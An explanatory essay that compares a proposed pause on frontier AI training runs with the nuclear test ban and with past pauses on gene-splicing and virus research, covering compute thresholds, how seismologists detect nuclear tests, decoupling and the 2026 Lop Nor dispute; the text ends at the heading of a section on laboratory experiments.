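# What an AI pause would stop: training runs compared with weapons tests, laboratory experiments and research funding

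## What a pause stops, and three questions to ask of it

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to an activity. It can be voluntary or binding, and it leaves open whether the activity will resume. In the 1990s the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stopped nuclear test explosions. In July 1974 eleven scientists asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, which join DNA from different organisms. In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new grants for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

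Campaigners and researchers who want a pause in artificial intelligence (AI) often cite halts of this kind as precedents. But one of these three halts stopped an explosion, another a class of laboratory work, and the third a payment, so what held for one does not necessarily hold for another, let alone for training an AI model.

### The object of a pause

The object of a pause is the event, activity, resource or payment that the rule forbids while the pause lasts. It is easy to confuse with the purpose, which is to avoid some harm. The addressee is whoever must stop. Enforcement covers how anyone checks that the addressee has stopped, and what happens if it hasn't.

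The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), as published by the Centre for International Law, sets out its purpose, prohibition and enforcement separately. The preamble states the purpose, which is to constrain the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. Article I binds each "State Party" and prohibits any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion". Later articles cover verification and sanctions. A state that improves its weapons without a nuclear explosion therefore works against the treaty's purpose but does not violate Article I. The treaty is still not in force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), so the halt in testing rests on voluntary moratoria.

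Two pauses can also have the same purpose but stop different things. In its notice of October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for a defined set of virus projects, and encouraged researchers, including those it did not fund, to stop the work voluntarily. Both pauses responded to the same worry and used the same definition of the research, but a laboratory with private money could continue the experiments without breaking the funding pause.

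### Detectability, divisibility, reversibility

Detectability is how likely an outsider is to notice a forbidden act and to tell it apart from permitted ones. The outsider has to manage both, so the chance of detection is a product:

P(detection) = P(notice) × P(tell apart, given notice)

If, for example, an outsider notices nine in ten breaches but can identify only a third of those as breaches, the outsider will detect three in ten. The outsider can also mistake a permitted act for a breach and accuse somebody who has kept the rule.

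Nuclear policy has examples of both factors. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a paper for the Singapore institute RSIS, Cleobury (2024) points out that a nuclear test would obviously breach a moratorium on testing. Several nuclear powers have also declared moratoria on making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium for bombs, but he thinks it is hard to know whether they have stopped. A hidden plant is hard to notice, and an inspector who does find a uranium enrichment plant still has to work out whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material. The second factor was harder still to judge in the 2014 funding pause. The rule exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the researchers could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. Two laboratories might handle the same virus with the same equipment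 and differ only in what their researchers expected to happen.

Divisibility is how far someone can split the forbidden thing into parts that each stay within the rule and together give the same result. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a depositor with $12,000 to hide might bring $4,000 on each of three days. This works only if the rule treats each deposit separately, and US law makes such splitting an offence in itself. Divisibility therefore depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the thing being split. It also depends on whether the parts add up to the whole. Three deposits of $4,000 make $12,000, but three short experiments may be worth much less than one long one.

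Reversibility involves two questions, whether anyone can undo the results of an activity and how fast the activity can restart once the pause ends or somebody breaks it. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, raised the concern that new DNA placed in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, might spread widely among people, animals and plants. It is hard to see how anyone could have reversed that spread. On the second question, Cleobury raises the case of a country that observes a moratorium on testing while secretly building up its capability to test, intending to revoke the moratorium later.

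A party's breakout time is how long it needs to reach the forbidden capability after breaking an agreement, and it can change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI pause between rival powers in which the most advanced systems stop improving while computing capacity keeps growing. A party advancing in secret then reaches the level of those systems sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

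Reversibility also decides how quick detection has to be. If the results of a breach can be undone, outsiders may find it late and still repair the damage. If they cannot, the outsiders have to notice the act, identify it and respond before it is complete:

t(notice) + t(identify) + t(respond) < t(act)

Where the act is too quick for that, detection can still deter or punish, but it cannot prevent.

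### What a frontier training run is

A frontier training run is the computation that produces, or substantially improves, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, written by researchers who want to stop work towards AI that outdoes humans at every mental task. An automated process, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly in small steps, and this produces the model's abilities.

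A frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to do the arithmetic. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, gives the example of the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra. Going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by members of a research group that includes Holliday. They advocate a pause, and a large figure helps their case that nobody could hide such a run.

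Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. In it, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text, and acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Post-training is any later training of the model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the process strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change its weights. Chips used for inference can often be used for training too, so the same building may hold a training run one month and serve customers the next.

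A training run also has no natural end date. Developers can post-train a model, release it, and then post-train it again, and whether that counts as one run or two is partly a matter of convention.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total follows from four quantities:

C = n × r × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, r is the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, and t is the running time in seconds. Analysts state the capacity of other hardware in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. A thousand H100s running at half their peak perform 10^24 FLOP in two million seconds, or about 23 days. Sixteen of them would need about four years.

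A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has two of them:

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

For comparison, the paper cites estimates of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier when it was written. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The FLOP threshold applies to C, but a person outside the building can at best count the chips and guess at the formula's other terms, so a limit on FLOP needs a limit on chips alongside it.

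The drafters use computation as a stand-in for what they care about, the capability of the finished model. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a run of 10^24 FLOP becomes more dangerous every year that this progress continues. Scher and colleagues concede this, so they would also restrict research into better methods.

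Much of that research takes place in small experiments before any large run begins. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the new methods that went into two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP of total computation. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed can do that much computation in three days. But practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly at scale, and for some of the most important methods the benefit changes with the size of the run. Developers therefore run experiments of increasing size before committing a data centre to the full run, and a rule-maker could in principle set the limit at any point in that range.

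### The object in the 2023 open letter

The best-known call for an AI pause covered only large training runs. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, has more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, and expressly excluded AI development in general. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The pause was meant to gain time for shared safety protocols against risks that ranged, in the letter's account, from propaganda to loss of control over civilisation. The letter contains little on enforcement beyond the demand that the pause be "public and verifiable".

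"More powerful than GPT-4" is an awkward description of that class, because power is a property of the finished system and a lab has to know whether the rule covers a run before it starts. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) described the pause as applying to models "larger than GPT-4". The institute also responded to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful" means. It offered total computation as a good proxy and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold.

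These measures do not cover the same training runs. A developer chooses a model's size in advance, uses more computation as the run proceeds, and learns how powerful the model is only by testing it afterwards. With better methods, a lab could use less computation than GPT-4 required and still produce a more powerful model. That would comply with the FAQ's version of the pause but violate the letter's.

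Later proposals changed the target further. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would forbid an outcome without specifying which activities lead to it. Holliday and his co-authors' plan, *The hardwired pause*, would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, and Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, also wants to target the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime of compute thresholds and research restrictions that would also require monitoring of even small clusters of chips if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model, so the rules would cover inference too.

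These differences matter in practice. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News. In the same essay Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) objects to that sentence in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* because he wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei's positions are consistent, since he delayed one stage of one training run and rejected a halt to AI development as a whole. He and Lifland disagree about what a pause should stop at least as much as about how dangerous AI is.

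Most of these proposals still start with the training run, and banning runs raises three questions of fact. First, could an outsider detect a run and distinguish it from a data centre answering customers' questions? Second, could a developer split a run into permitted pieces and still end up with the same model? Third, could anyone take the model back afterwards, and how soon could a halted developer resume training? A run may resemble a nuclear explosion on one of these questions and a laboratory experiment or a research grant on another.

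## Nuclear explosions as the object of a ban

The ban on nuclear testing prohibits the most conspicuous activity of all the halts that campaigners cite as precedents for an AI pause. A large underground explosion shakes the ground on other continents, and seismologists can work out when and where it happened. But the ban also covers explosions too weak for distant instruments to record, and the governments that negotiated it never wrote down a definition of an explosion.

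The size of a nuclear explosion, or its yield, is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tonnes. The explosions now in dispute have much smaller yields, from several hundred tonnes down to less than a kilogram.

### Detecting an underground test

A state that wanted to test in secret would probably go underground, where rock hides the flash and holds in much of the radioactivity. In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the bomb tightly into the rock. The explosion melts and crushes the nearest rock, opens a cavity and pushes outwards in every direction. The push travels as a P-wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along its direction of travel. P-waves are the fastest seismic waves, so they reach a station first. An earthquake usually begins when two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces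 S-waves more effectively than an explosion does. S-waves shake the rock from side to side. Seismologists compare the two types of wave to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes another way to tell explosions from earthquakes. When a shallow earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times as large as the explosion's. The comparison usually fails for events much below magnitude 4, because their surface waves are too weak to detect at long range.

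Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of wave strength, so one whole step up means ten times as much ground motion. A decade later the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), from the same family of US academies, related magnitude m to yield Y in kilotons, for small explosions packed into hard rock:

m = 4.45 + log₁₀(Y)

A one-kiloton explosion produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a 100-tonne explosion produces 3.45. Where the Earth's crust transmits waves poorly, one kiloton produces only 4.05, so a given magnitude implies two and a half times the yield.

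Detection also depends on the distance to the seismic stations. Waves that pass through the Earth's deep interior reach stations thousands of kilometres away, but those from explosions below a kiloton may be too weak to detect. Waves that travel through the shallow layers are stronger within about 1,200 kilometres, but harder to interpret. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western seismologists gained access to old recordings of these shallow waves made in Central Asia. They found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan that the distant recordings had not revealed, most of them below a kiloton. A tester therefore has to consider later analysts with better data as well as the stations operating at the time.

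The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified and operating (CTBTO 2026). Besides seismometers, the network has underwater microphones that can detect an explosion of a few kilograms in most of the deep ocean from thousands of kilometres away. It also has detectors for infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which are most useful for explosions in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. These are the most important evidence that an explosion was nuclear, since a single buried charge of chemical explosive can produce the same seismic waves as a small nuclear bomb. Underground tests have often leaked radioactivity. Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences report leaks from every underground test at Novaya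 Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, and from about half of those at Semipalatinsk.

Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the monitoring network can detect tests down to about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and that it detected all six tests North Korea declared. That record is weaker evidence about secret tests than about open ones, because North Korea had good reason to want its tests noticed. In May 1998 India's government announced two small tests, but the regional stations that had recorded a larger Indian test two days earlier detected nothing. Either the explosions were very small or they never happened.

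Other estimates are lower than 500 tonnes. The National Research Council calculated that the main seismic stations had a nine in ten chance of detecting a 90-tonne explosion in much of Asia, Europe and North Africa. But analysts must also distinguish the explosion from an earthquake. A 90-tonne test has a magnitude of about 3.4, and some 60,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more happen every year. When the CTBTO restated its 500-tonne figure in February 2026, it referred to "identifying" events consistent with a test, which is harder than detecting them and probably explains part of the gap between the estimates. In April 2026 Rudaw reported that Floyd admitted his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

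### Firing in a cavity

A tester can also weaken the waves at their source. In decoupling, the bomb goes off in the middle of a large underground chamber instead of in tight contact with the rock. Most of the energy then raises the pressure of the gas in the chamber, and if the walls flex without cracking, little of it turns into seismic waves. The decoupling factor D compares the true yield with the one that distant seismologists would infer:

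D = Y(true) / Y(apparent)

Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, known as decoupling, weakens its seismic waves. The largest reduction on record is by a factor of about 70. In 1966 the United States fired a nuclear bomb with a yield of 380 tonnes in a salt dome in Mississippi, inside the cavity left by an earlier explosion of 5.3 kilotons. The waves matched those of a 5.4-tonne explosion in close contact with the rock. Ten years later the Soviet Union tried the same with 8 to 10 kilotons, but the salt cavity was too small for that yield and reduced the waves only by a factor of about 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded them. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. The National Research Council expects a factor of 20 to 40 there, based on small chemical explosions.

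Suppose that a station records an event of magnitude 2.75. If it was a nuclear explosion, the Council's formula gives

log₁₀(Y) = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70, so Y ≈ 0.02 kilotons

or 20 tonnes. A cavity multiplies this by the decoupling factor:

| Where the bomb went off | Decoupling factor | Yield at magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock | 1 | About 20 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | About 400 to 800 tonnes |
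| Cavity in salt | 70 | About 1,400 tonnes |

Even the first row is approximate. The National Academy of Sciences compared two formulas for estimating yield in hard rock. At magnitude 2.75, one gives 5 tonnes and the other 22. The same reading could come from an explosion of anywhere from a few tonnes to more than a kiloton, depending on what the analyst assumes about the rock and the hole.

The chamber needed to cut the seismic signal by a factor of 70 would be hard to build. To fully decouple a one-kiloton explosion in salt about a kilometre down, engineers would need a spherical cavity some 50 metres across that can hold gas at about 150 atmospheres without leaking. They would have to dispose of the excavated material unseen and keep everyone involved quiet, without being sure beforehand how well the cavity would work. The Council concluded that evasion becomes less and less credible as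 yields rise above a kiloton.

A weapons programme usually needs several tests, and each one adds to the risk of detection. If each test independently has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, n tests all escape with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 percent for two tests, 73 percent for three and 35 percent for ten. A state that needs only one test, for instance to confirm the repair of a warhead, is less likely to be caught.

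### The Lop Nor dispute

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. The alleged site was Lop Nor in western China, where the country had tested until 1996. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. Earlier US reports had expressed only "concerns".

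The CTBTO responded the same day. Floyd said that its network had detected no event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged explosion, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. Li Song, China's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, relied on that statement when he rejected the charge on 11 February (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In Beijing, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's announcement that American testing would resume just before describing the alleged Chinese tests.

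On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, that the event had a magnitude of about 2.75. According to RBC-Ukraine, he saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, because the data fitted neither mining blasts nor an earthquake. CTBTO then said in another statement that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day in question. It said that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

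Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned these events only in its second statement. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Floyd at first denied only that the network had recorded anything with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and a tremor can be too weak to show them. But a reasonable listener on 6 February would have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing of interest, and Li Song's denial relied on that impression.

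Independent analysts could not determine whether there had been an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal at the right time. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, which can point to an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. The one good station in this case was PS23 in Kazakhstan, which ThePrint identifies as part of the CTBTO network. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes and places the events well over 100 kilometres from the Chinese test site. The two published positions are about 60 kilometres apart. NORSAR warned that the location was uncertain, so neither distance is strong evidence.

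In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. However, the site is large, and a small test deep in a tunnel might not leave a mark on the surface. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest why US officials might know more than outsiders. Between 2021 and 2023, the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground to learn what a small, muffled nuclear test would look like to various sensors. The results could have helped it reinterpret data from 2020.

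The geology is also disputed. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nor as a salt lake well suited to decoupling, whereas Liang reports that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock. If a bomb went off in a hard-rock cavity, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to 400 to 800 tonnes, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". This is weak evidence for his charge, because a factor of 20 to 40 would give a yield of hundreds of tonnes for any tremor of about this size, so the calculation shows only that a concealed test is possible.

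Radioactive gas or dust would be much better evidence, but nobody has announced finding any. The public evidence does not prove the accusation, but China cannot disprove it either. An earlier case is more encouraging. On 31 December 1992, a seismic event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists took several months to identify it as a very small earthquake, and they had to learn more about how seismic waves travel in that region to do so.

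The accusation also came more than five years after the event, too late for outsiders to collect fresh evidence. Even instant detection could not have stopped an explosion, which, unlike an AI training run, is over in less than a second.

### Three inspections or seven

Under the treaty, a state can ask for an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The inspection goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council vote for it. These inspections will not be available until the treaty enters into force.

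Disagreement over inspections also kept the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from banning every kind of test in the early 1960s. Seismology was much cruder then, and many tremors in the Soviet Union could have been either earthquakes or explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three foreign inspections a year. The Americans had once wanted about twenty and by early 1963 would accept seven, but neither side moved further. That summer the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they kept testing underground for almost three more decades.

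Better science could not have produced the right number of inspections. Suppose that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and that inspectors chose among them at random. With seven visits, they would have a one in ten chance of visiting the site of a single hidden test. With three, the chance would be about one in 23. Better seismometers can reduce the 70, and good intelligence can improve the choice of sites, but seismology can't establish that one chance in ten deters a government and one in 23 doesn't. The disagreement over the number reflected how much each side distrusted the other. President Kennedy had to think about what the Senate would approve, and Khrushchev about how much foreign inspectors might see of his country's military secrets.

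Governments still have to choose how much doubt to accept. They could ask which undetected tests would matter, as the National Research Council did. It concluded that tests below one tonne, the most likely to escape notice, offered no significant advantage. It thought that hidden tests of up to a few hundred tonnes could help an experienced nuclear power to modernise its arsenal, but that the United States could respond without testing. Governments could instead require verification to detect every explosion, a standard it will always fail to meet. Someone who prefers that standard will read the Lop Nor affair as proof that the ban doesn't work, while a follower of the Council might reply that disputes are to be expected over events at the edge of detection.

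In *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban*, written during the negotiations, Arnett (1994) called such challenge inspections primarily political and said that even air and soil samples might not convince a hostile audience. Politics can also limit ordinary visits. *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites* (von Hippel, 2020) recounts that physicists from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos visited China's test site at Lop Nor ten times between 1990 and 2001. When a Chinese delegation made a return visit, the US Department of Energy refused to let it see the American test site. China has since shown no interest in such openness unless the United States goes first.

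### Where a test begins

A nuclear explosion cannot be carried out in stages, but states have argued about how small one can be before it no longer counts as an explosion. If a ban exempts small tests, weapons designers have a reason to see how much they can learn below the limit.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried a high limit first. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 they promised not to test weapons underground above 150 kilotons, ten times the Hiroshima yield. This changed the job of the seismologists. They no longer had to establish whether a test had taken place, which was obvious at such yields, but how large it had been, and the answer depended on local geology. For larger explosions at Semipalatinsk, the National Academy of Sciences gives this formula:

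m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

The constant is about 4.25 at the northern part of Novaya Zemlya. A legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk produces a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who mistakenly used the Novaya Zemlya constant would estimate nearly 280 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. An analyst who made the opposite mistake would take an illegal 280-kiloton test at Novaya Zemlya for a legal one of 150 kilotons. The two governments argued for years about how magnitude relates to yield, and ratified the treaty only in 1990, after negotiating new verification rules.

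A limit of zero avoids this measurement problem but creates another with very small explosions, a problem that had already come up much earlier. During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, American designers discovered that some warheads already in production might not be safe in an accident. They used what they called hydronuclear experiments to find out whether a bullet that set off the chemical explosive at a single point would cause a nuclear explosion. They removed most of the plutonium or uranium from a warhead, detonated the explosive, and repeated this with slightly more nuclear material each time until they had their answer. The Los Alamos laboratory carried out 35 such experiments and the Livermore laboratory 11. President Eisenhower ruled that they were not nuclear weapon tests, provided that each released no more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The largest released the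 equivalent of less than a hundredth of a pound.

Soviet scientists classed experiments with yields of up to 100 kilograms of TNT equivalent as hydronuclear, while the traditional American limit was 2 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, classified anything below a tonne as a laboratory experiment and left it out of his catalogue of Soviet tests.

When negotiators began work on a complete ban in 1994, all participating states agreed that it should have no yield threshold. Yet all five permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments possible, as Arnett, in *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, records. Their ideas of a small experiment differed enormously. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, give the positions that the governments were then taking in private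 talks:

| State | Yield it wanted to keep permissible |
|---|---|
| United States | Up to 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | Reportedly about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | A few tonnes to tens of tonnes |
| France | 100 to 200 tonnes |

China had no fixed figure and would accept a true zero, but if the others insisted on an exemption, it wanted a large one to make up for its weaker computer modelling. The top of France's range was about 100,000 times the American limit. The difference had military value because at 100 to 200 tonnes designers can begin to study fusion, which most modern warheads use to increase their yield. Cochran and Paine argued that even the American exemption should go, because it offered little for the safety of existing weapons and because preparations for a permitted test would be hard to distinguish from those for a forbidden one.

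In August 1995 President Clinton backed a ban with no such exemption, and the 1996 treaty has none. But the treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The US government had decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, because every laboratory wanted to be sure that its own permitted experiments would not count as explosions.

### Zero yield

The usual reading of the treaty, called zero yield, forbids any explosive experiment with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases. The name is slightly misleading. In a chain reaction, the splitting, or fission, of one atomic nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If each fission causes an average of k fissions in the next generation, the number of fissions per generation is multiplied by kⁿ after n generations. The reaction is supercritical and grows if k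 is above 1, and is subcritical and dies out if k is below 1.

A subcritical experiment still releases some nuclear energy. One initial fission leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

fissions. Von Hippel describes planned American experiments in which k would reach about 0.95, so each initial fission would lead to about 20 in all. With some ten billion fissions altogether, the nuclear energy would come to 0.3 joules, as much as in less than a tenth of a milligram of explosive. The United States considers this legal and carried out 28 subcritical experiments in Nevada between 1997 and August 2016, according to a background report on the treaty by the Congressional Research Service (2016).

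An experiment with a k of 0.95 is therefore legal, and one with a k of 1.05 is not. The distinction is clear to a physicist, but to anyone outside the tunnel both experiments look like small chemical explosions in a sealed steel vessel. The National Research Council knew of no remote technique that could detect the banned kind, and even inspectors living at the site might struggle to tell the two apart.

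The line is also less settled in law than in physics. Britain's ambassador said in 1995 that the treaty should permit no test explosion with any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small", and the chief Russian negotiator later described the permitted explosive experiments as purely chemical. Taken literally, either statement would rule out the American experiments. In 2011 the State Department collected such remarks and concluded that all parties had understood the ban as zero yield. In 2019, while accusing Russia of cheating, it said that American efforts had not produced a documented agreement among the nuclear powers on what a nuclear explosion is. The following year it charged that Russia had failed to adhere to "the U.S. zero-yield standard", and it kept the evidence secret.

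In *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel (2023) suggest that Russia might conduct tests below a tonne, despite their limited use, to save money. A supercritical experiment produces many more fissions than a subcritical one, so it is easier to measure. The United States has to spend some $2 billion on an underground electron accelerator and other equipment to get comparable information from subcritical experiments. The three regard any violations at this level as inconsequential, and they propose a way to check for them. Neutrons from an experiment make the steel vessel around it slightly radioactive, so inspectors could measure the vessel months or years later and calculate how much fission had taken place inside. This would work only if the host country declared its experiments and stopped burying the vessels.

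Small tests cannot replace a large one, however lawyers define a banned explosion. A thousand one-tonne experiments would not show a designer how a one-kiloton fusion stage behaves, because none of them would reach the necessary temperatures and pressures. The National Research Council judged that Russia and China could not confidently deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their past test experience without several explosions of more than a kiloton each, and that other states would need such tests to develop modern hydrogen bombs. Monitoring would probably detect explosions of that size.

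Designers get round the ban more by replacing tests than by splitting them. They combine subcritical experiments with X-ray images, computer models and records of past explosions. The nuclear powers have maintained their arsenals this way since the 1990s, and some have modernised them. A state with no test experience and a modest industry could also build a simple fission bomb without testing, if it had the nuclear material. The ban therefore works best against ambitious new designs.

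### Why preparation stayed legal

The negotiators could also have banned the steps that lead up to an explosion. A Swedish draft of the treaty from December 1993 did ban "preparing" a nuclear explosion. A test may do lasting damage to the agreement, so it would help that a ban on preparation gives outsiders grounds to protest before the test happens.

Arnett's list of preparations for a test runs from setting up an organisation and discussing plans to building a device, digging a shaft and lowering the device into it. A country that is allowed to keep nuclear weapons does several of these things anyway. It maintains warheads, employs designers and may dig tunnels for subcritical experiments. Checking such activities would require inspections that neither the declared nuclear powers nor undeclared ones such as Israel, India and Pakistan were likely to accept. Arnett also doubted that banning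 preparations would achieve much. A government that had decided to break with the test ban would probably do so openly and for political reasons, and would be hard to dissuade.

Cochran and Paine agreed that a general ban on preparation would be unworkable, and suggested prohibiting only work at test sites to contain or measure a nuclear explosion. The final treaty left out even this narrower rule, and its Article I mentions only explosions. China's visible drilling and construction at Lop Nor in recent years is therefore not in itself a violation, whatever its purpose, and states can shorten the time they would need to resume testing without breaking any rule.

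### Undoing a test, and resuming

The test ban cannot erase what weapons designers learned from earlier tests, so it preserves the advantage of whichever country tested most before it began. The United States carried out 1,054 tests, including 24 jointly with Britain, and China carried out 45. Rodgers and Bermudez argue from these unequal records that the United States should not resume testing, since its rivals have more left to learn. The same gap suggests that China, which has tested far less than the United States or Russia, could gain from a hidden test.

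The halt itself is easier to undo, as the moratorium of 1958 showed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by the end of that year while they negotiated, but no signed agreement bound them to stop. A year later Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It resumed on 1 September and carried out dozens of explosions by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. A series on that scale takes months to organise, so the work must have begun while the moratorium still held. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September.

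No nuclear power is likely to restart on such a scale today. In January 2002 a Pentagon official said that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to carry out a test after deciding to do so, and that the government planned to shorten this. France has dismantled its Pacific test site, and Britain, which used to test in Nevada, has none of its own. Russia and China have kept theirs active. Some members of the moratorium would therefore find it much harder than others to resume testing, and each has a reason to stay ready in case another resumes first.

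American law does little to prevent new US nuclear tests. A 1992 statute banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, so US restraint now appears to depend on presidential policy.

That policy came into question on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Floyd said the same day that the monitoring network would detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere, a more confident claim than his later one about 500 tonnes (Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, soon proposed starting preparations for a test and said that one could be held at Novaya Zemlya at short notice. Osugi fears that a single American explosion could set off a series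 of tests by other countries.

As of April 2026 these were still threats. No state had declared a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017, and China was calling on all five established nuclear powers to renew their moratoria. By the CTBTO's count in February, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until nine more of 44 named states ratify it. The nine include the United States and China, which have never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

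## Laboratory experiments as the object of a pause

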